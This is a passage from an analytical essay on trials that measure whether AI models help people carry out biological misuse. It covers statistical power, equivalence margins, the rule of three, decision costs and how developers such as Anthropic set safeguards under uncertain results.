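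The commentary also points to a case that neither trial covered, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would then need far less manual skill, but design mistakes could still ruin the work.

### Why the trials cannot isolate one cause

The laboratory trial and the written tests differed in more than the need for manual skill. Most written questions took no more than 90 minutes and stood alone, while each laboratory task took weeks and involved a chain of steps, so an early mistake could ruin everything after it. Laboratory participants were also less able to benefit from a single good answer, because they still had to carry it out. Any of these differences could reduce uplift even if novices had perfect laboratory technique.

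The participants and designs differed too. Active Site mostly recruited undergraduates and kept each of them in a single arm for eight weeks, whereas most of the answers in the written study came from ten people who switched between arms.

OpenAI's experts and Anthropic's biologists are a closer match in some ways. Both groups had advanced training, wrote answers instead of doing laboratory work, and used models without the usual refusals. But Anthropic's participants had newer models, research tools and 16 hours, while OpenAI's had GPT-4 without browsing and typically worked for about three hours. The tasks and scoring also differed. Better models probably contributed to Anthropic's larger uplift, but these trials don't isolate their effect.

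Even Anthropic's virology series, which kept the same kind of task, changed the time allowed along with the model. Similarly, the 13-hour task in the study by Zhang and colleagues was longer than the other tasks and also came with the key paper, so either difference could explain its lack of uplift.

A trial could separate some of these causes by giving novices a written test on a procedure and then asking the same people to carry it out. Researchers would randomly assign who could use a model at each stage. If models improved the written answers but not the laboratory results, the researchers could look for the step where the benefit disappeared.

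### Biases that could exaggerate uplift

Small trials can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, as in the Mythos Preview trial, a difference must exceed about one standard deviation to be significant in a standard two-sided test. If the true effect were 0.7 standard deviations, any significant positive result would overstate it by at least half. Readers who look only at the significant results from many small trials will therefore overestimate uplift.

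Most of the virology trials found effects in the same direction, and critical failures fell as scores rose, which is some evidence that Anthropic's results are not false alarms. But the exact ratios deserve little confidence. Developers also choose the task, the rubric and the comparison group, and their incentives are mixed, because a large effect makes a model look capable but can also oblige them to add expensive safeguards.

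Scoring can reward detail that a model supplies easily. In an automated virology test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than some earlier models because its shorter answers skipped small steps that earned points, which Anthropic did not consider a real loss of ability. The same bias could inflate scores in a human trial, where people who paste in a model's long answer may earn points without having a more workable plan. Counting critical failures reduces this problem, though a longer protocol may also be more likely to mention a step whose absence counts as a failure.

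Response length matters less in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Responses in the model arm averaged about 38 words longer, but several of the largest sets asked people to select correct statements from a list, where extra words don't raise the score.

A more serious concern is that their tasks came from benchmarks. Leading models could already beat experts on the virology questions, so people could improve their scores just by passing on a model's answers. About 80% of participants who had models asked them for direct answers to key questions. The uplift on the test is real, but it may not carry over to a project where nobody has written the questions in advance.

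People using models did outperform models alone on one question set, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a broad and difficult test. They scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. However, a few participants found questions from this set online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Participants also had search tools that the models working alone lacked. The result is therefore weak evidence that the people added something of their own.

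The internet arm may also have put in less effort. Participants answering the written questions knew when they had to work without a model, and most were paid by the hour with no reward for accuracy. They could stop once they felt they were making no progress. Someone who had used a model on the previous question might well give up sooner without one, which would make the measured uplift too large. An attacker who cared about the result would have more reason to keep searching.

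## What a null result can rule out

Researchers can use a trial to show that a model's uplift is probably smaller than a stated amount, but not that it is exactly zero, because some effects are always too small to detect. A developer who wants to claim "no uplift" should therefore claim "no uplift above X" and defend the choice of X, which statisticians call the margin.

### Testing whether an effect is small

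The standard way to rule out a meaningful effect is an equivalence test, which checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the model makes a difference large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference. Data from a small, noisy trial usually contradict neither assumption, so the result is inconclusive.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. Applied to RAND's planning exercise with a margin of one point, it works like this:

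1. Fix the margin, ideally before seeing any data. Here, a change of less than one point on the 9-point scale counts as too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true effect could be +1 or more. The observed difference was −0.22 and its standard error 0.46, so the test statistic is (−0.22 − 1) / 0.46, or about −2.7. The p-value is 0.01, which rules out an improvement that large.
3. Test whether the true effect could be −1 or less. The statistic is (−0.22 + 1) / 0.46, or about 1.7, and the p-value is 0.06. That is not low enough to rule out such a decline.
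4. Conclude that the arms are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

RAND's result fails the equivalence test only because the models might have made the plans more than a point worse, which is not a safety concern. The right choice for misuse trials is to run the upper test alone, which Lakens notes researchers can do when they only want to know whether an effect is smaller than some limit.

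A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion with less arithmetic. The level is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate. For the RAND result, the interval runs from about −1.06 to +0.61 points, so the result passes the upper test for any margin above 0.61 points.

### RAND and Active Site at several margins

Neither trial fixed a margin beforehand, so the p-values below are new calculations that show what each result could have supported.

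| Trial | Uplift to rule out | P-value | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, both models | Half a point or more | 0.07 | No |
| Mouton and colleagues, both models | One point or more | 0.01 | Yes |
| Mouton and colleagues, model A only | One point or more | 0.13 | No |
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | Success rate at least doubled | 0.07 | No |
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | Success rate at least tripled | 0.01 | Yes |
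| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | At least 10 percentage points | Below 0.01 | Yes |

The RAND result rules out a one-point gain only for the average of its two models. Model B's low scores pull that average down, and the results for model A alone do not rule out a gain of that size.

The Active Site result looks more or less reassuring depending on how the margin is expressed. The 90% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.28 to 2.2, so a doubling is still possible. In percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 5, which rules out a 10-point rise. Both are correct because the true success rate without models could well be below the observed 6.6%, and a rise from 4% to 8% would be a doubling of only four points.

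Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. For the core tasks, the results support that conclusion if "substantially" means tripling the success rate, but they can't rule out a doubling. If a model truly made no difference, a trial would need about 380 people per arm, five times as many as Active Site's had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

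Drug regulators use a much stricter margin. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), a company that wants to show that a generic drug matches the original must show that the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25. Ruling out a 25% rise in Active Site's success rate would take about 3,500 people per arm. It would be unreasonable to demand the same standard here, because the drug standard compares average measurements, which are less noisy than rare successes. But a finding of "no difference" in a laboratory trial is far weaker than what regulators mean by that phrase.

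### When nobody succeeds

If nobody in a trial succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate. This approximation, called the rule of three, slightly overstates the limit in small samples.

| Result with a model | Sample | Rule of three | Exact limit |
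|---|---|---|---|
| No satisfactory attack plan (RAND, including the extra cells) | 11 teams | 27% | 24% |
| No complete virology protocol (Anthropic, Mythos Preview) | 12 people | 25% | 22% |
| No novice with full control of a machine (Meta) | 31 people | 10% | 9% |

These limits are useful even without an internet arm, because uplift in percentage points can't be larger than the success rate with the model. If no more than 22% of biologists can write a complete protocol with a model, the model can't have raised their success rate by more than 22 points.

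But 22% is a very high limit for something this dangerous. Lowering it to 1% would take a trial of 300 people, all of whom failed, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people. The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the people of concern, and a dozen volunteers are unlikely to include anyone as capable and persistent as an exceptional attacker.

### Why the margin is hard to set

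In psychology, where theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That is a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model, because a developer with a small budget could test fewer people, get a wider margin and dismiss more uplift as unimportant. Tomek and colleagues say that the margin should reflect the consequences of acting on the result, which here means working backwards from the harm.

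The harm from AI misuse depends on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Trials measure only the likelihood of success, and only on proxy tasks.

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | Risk ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | One in 2,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 | One in 20 years |
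| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 11 | One in 2 years |
| 5% | 5.1% | 1.02 | One in 2 years |

The first two rows have the same risk ratio but differ a hundredfold in harm. The last two have the same harm, although a trial would probably report the last as no effect. Even the harm in the first row may not be negligible. If a successful attack would kill ten million people, one extra success in 2,000 years averages 5,000 deaths a year.

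An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A model might do nothing for 98% of people and turn the other 2% from failures into successes. In a trial with 75 people per arm, that would mean one or two extra successes, too few to distinguish from luck. The same effect would produce ten extra successes among 500 real attempts.

Forecasts are one way to connect a trial result with harm. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of the model arm and 5% of the internet arm finished. The panel's median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

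The Active Site result easily rules out a fivefold uplift like the one in the first scenario. But a fivefold margin would be too generous if the forecasters are right, because an extra 0.4% chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people means 400 expected deaths in that year. The forecasters' estimates are guesses about an event with almost no track record, and they include laboratory accidents, so they are more useful for judging whether a margin is far too wide than for choosing an exact one.

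### What a missed danger costs

Researchers can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives dangerous uplift. Adding unnecessary safeguards does 10 units of harm, in lost engineering time and refused questions from legitimate scientists. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 1,000 units of harm. For simplicity, assume safeguards work perfectly.

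The developer runs a trial at the usual 5% significance level and gets a null result.

| Trial's power | Chance the model is dangerous after a null result | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost of unneeded safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 10% | 100 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 7.6% | 76 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 2.3% | 23 | 9.8 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 6 | 9.9 |

A null result from the weak trial should make the developer only slightly less worried, and leaving out the safeguards would be a serious mistake. With these costs, a null result justifies leaving them out only if the trial had at least 91% power, which is more than the customary 80%. This supports Vaccaro and colleagues' demand for 95% power in misuse research.

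A more lenient significance threshold offers limited help. If the developer accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, the weak trial's power would double to about 61%, but a null result would still leave a 5% chance that the model is dangerous.

The conclusion depends on the invented costs. If a missed danger cost only 100 units, even the weak trial's null result would just about justify leaving out the safeguards. So people may agree on the statistics but disagree about whether a null result is reassuring, because they differ on how bad an attack would be or how likely the model was to be dangerous before the trial.

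A mistake does more harm if the developer can't correct it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards when a later trial finds uplift. It can't do that for a model that people have already downloaded, so the same null result should carry less weight for a downloadable model.

### Experts or novices

A margin applies only to people like those in the trial. Active Site tested novices, so its upper limit of 2.2 is not direct evidence about postgraduates or professional virologists.

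There is good reason to worry about experts first. They know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, so they should be able to get dangerous help from a model before novices can. By the time novices succeed in a trial, experts may have been benefiting for a year or more, so a policy that waits for novice uplift could act too late.

Past attacks are another reason to focus on trained people. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo with graduate degrees worked on its biological programme, and a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. A trained person who lacks one of the necessary skills may be closer to success than an undergraduate who lacks all of them.

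The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. An expert attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

That ratio alone doesn't settle which group is more dangerous. If a novice's chance of success is one in a million and an expert's is one in a hundred, experts are still the greater danger by a wide margin. The assumption that both groups are equally likely to want an attack also rests on very few cases. But novice uplift would matter a great deal if it arrived, because a model that brought novices close to expert ability would add a very large group to the small one that could already succeed without a model. Peppin and colleagues cite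 estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

The trials so far don't show clearly whether experts or novices gain more from AI. GPT-4 seemed to help OpenAI's experts more than its students, but the experts had a version that was less likely to refuse. Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal on written biology tasks. Both arguments may matter most for people in between, such as science graduates who are good at using AI, but few trials have tested this group separately.

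Righetti, writing for METR, points out that trials of experts are difficult to run because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Because experts differ so much, it would help to have each one do comparable tasks with and without a model, in random order.

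### Reassurance and its critics

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues published the best-known reassuring reading of the early results. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks: the RAND and OpenAI studies, one without an internet-only comparison, and one in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving enough detail to judge its significance. They concluded that access to information through then-current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone.

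The researchers who reviewed these studies call biological harm from AI a future risk, not an immediate threat. They base this partly on null results, but their stronger argument doesn't depend on them. An attacker has to obtain materials, do laboratory work and release the agent, and the studies covered only information and planning. The researchers recommend studying the whole chain, and say it would be irresponsible to take their findings as a dismissal of the risk.

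The paper's argument from null results is weaker. It criticizes the studies for small samples and immature methods, which are reasons to expect inconclusive results, but then treats the lack of significance as evidence that the models added little. Given RAND's wide interval and OpenAI's estimated gain of 0.88 points for experts, it would have been fairer to conclude that we don't know. The paper also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is reasonable for a claim that models are already dangerous, but a claim that they are safe needs evidence too.

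The forecasters who lowered their estimates after the Active Site trial had better grounds, because far fewer people with access to models finished than the panel had predicted. But the result applies only to novices in a laboratory, and the trial left many other routes to harm untested.

Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security". The first version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), identifies two flaws. Assessors assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and they use benchmarks that overlook how much AI can help both novices and skilled people.

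Brent and McKelvey dispute the first assumption by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training. They also review efforts to write down how to construct viruses, and argue that language models can describe the essential steps in words. They talked with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work without a teacher. But it concerns chemistry, and it is one success picked out from among an unknown number of failures. It also weakens the case for uplift, because the person succeeded without a language model. If written instructions are enough, the internet may already provide them, and a model would add less than Brent and McKelvey suggest. Their best response is that a model can find and organize scattered information and help when something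 goes wrong, which published instructions can't do.

Active Site's later results give some support to both sides. Five people in the internet arm completed the core tasks without a teacher, so a lack of hands-on experience is not an absolute barrier. But access to models that could describe the steps did not triple the number of people who completed them. The two sides most need to know what share of novices could follow accurate guidance, and conversations with a model can't show that.

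### How developers have used uncertain results

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Like an equivalence test, the policy placed the burden of proof on ruling uplift out. A developer relying on an ordinary significance test would have waited to find uplift before adding the safeguards.

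Anthropic later said that, as models improved on its evaluations, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it could remove or adjust the protections if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

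Anthropic could act quickly because, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing the safeguards when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. As in the cost example, Anthropic chose a modest, reversible expense over a small chance of a very large one.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The system card itself lists two biology uplift trials alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests.

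Anthropic now distinguishes help with known weapons from help with new ones. For new weapons, it asks whether a model could substitute for rare, world-class expertise. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model fell short, partly because it over-engineered its designs and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. It also cites a trial in which none of the participants' plans met the expert graders' standard. With ten participants, the exact upper limit for the true success rate is 26%, so the trial alone could not have shown that the model fell short, and the model's observed weaknesses are stronger evidence that it did.

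In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but as below the threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It described the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 as "limited", with some uncertainty, for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

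By September, Anthropic was releasing the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic again concluded that the model could not replace the specialized expertise needed for a new weapon. In an outside review of that conclusion, MCNAIR brought up the company's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations. The reviewers knew of no automated test for this threshold more recent than May.

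An overall assessment can draw on evidence that no single trial provides, which helps when the trials are small. But outsiders can't easily check words such as "limited" and "significantly". If Anthropic stated the largest uplift it would accept and the largest uplift its data couldn't rule out, readers could compare the two, even if the company then relied on other evidence to decide.

### Regular trials alongside benchmarks

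Full trials are too slow to run before every release. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Righetti therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each model, while researchers run large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps every six months, to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Testing several models together would be cheaper, because most of the money goes to recruiting people and setting up the laboratory. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared.

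He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. Running a hosted model at somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten safeguards after the next trial. The plan doesn't work if the model can't be withdrawn or if a single attack in the meantime would do too much harm. A six-month schedule helps only if results arrive faster than Active Site's did.

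Righetti also urges companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and to think beforehand about which results would trigger them. The choice of trigger could decide whether safeguards stay in place. If a developer had promised to keep its safeguards unless a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success rate, it would have had to keep them after Active Site's result. It could have relaxed them after the same result if it had promised only to rule out a rise of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger uplift.
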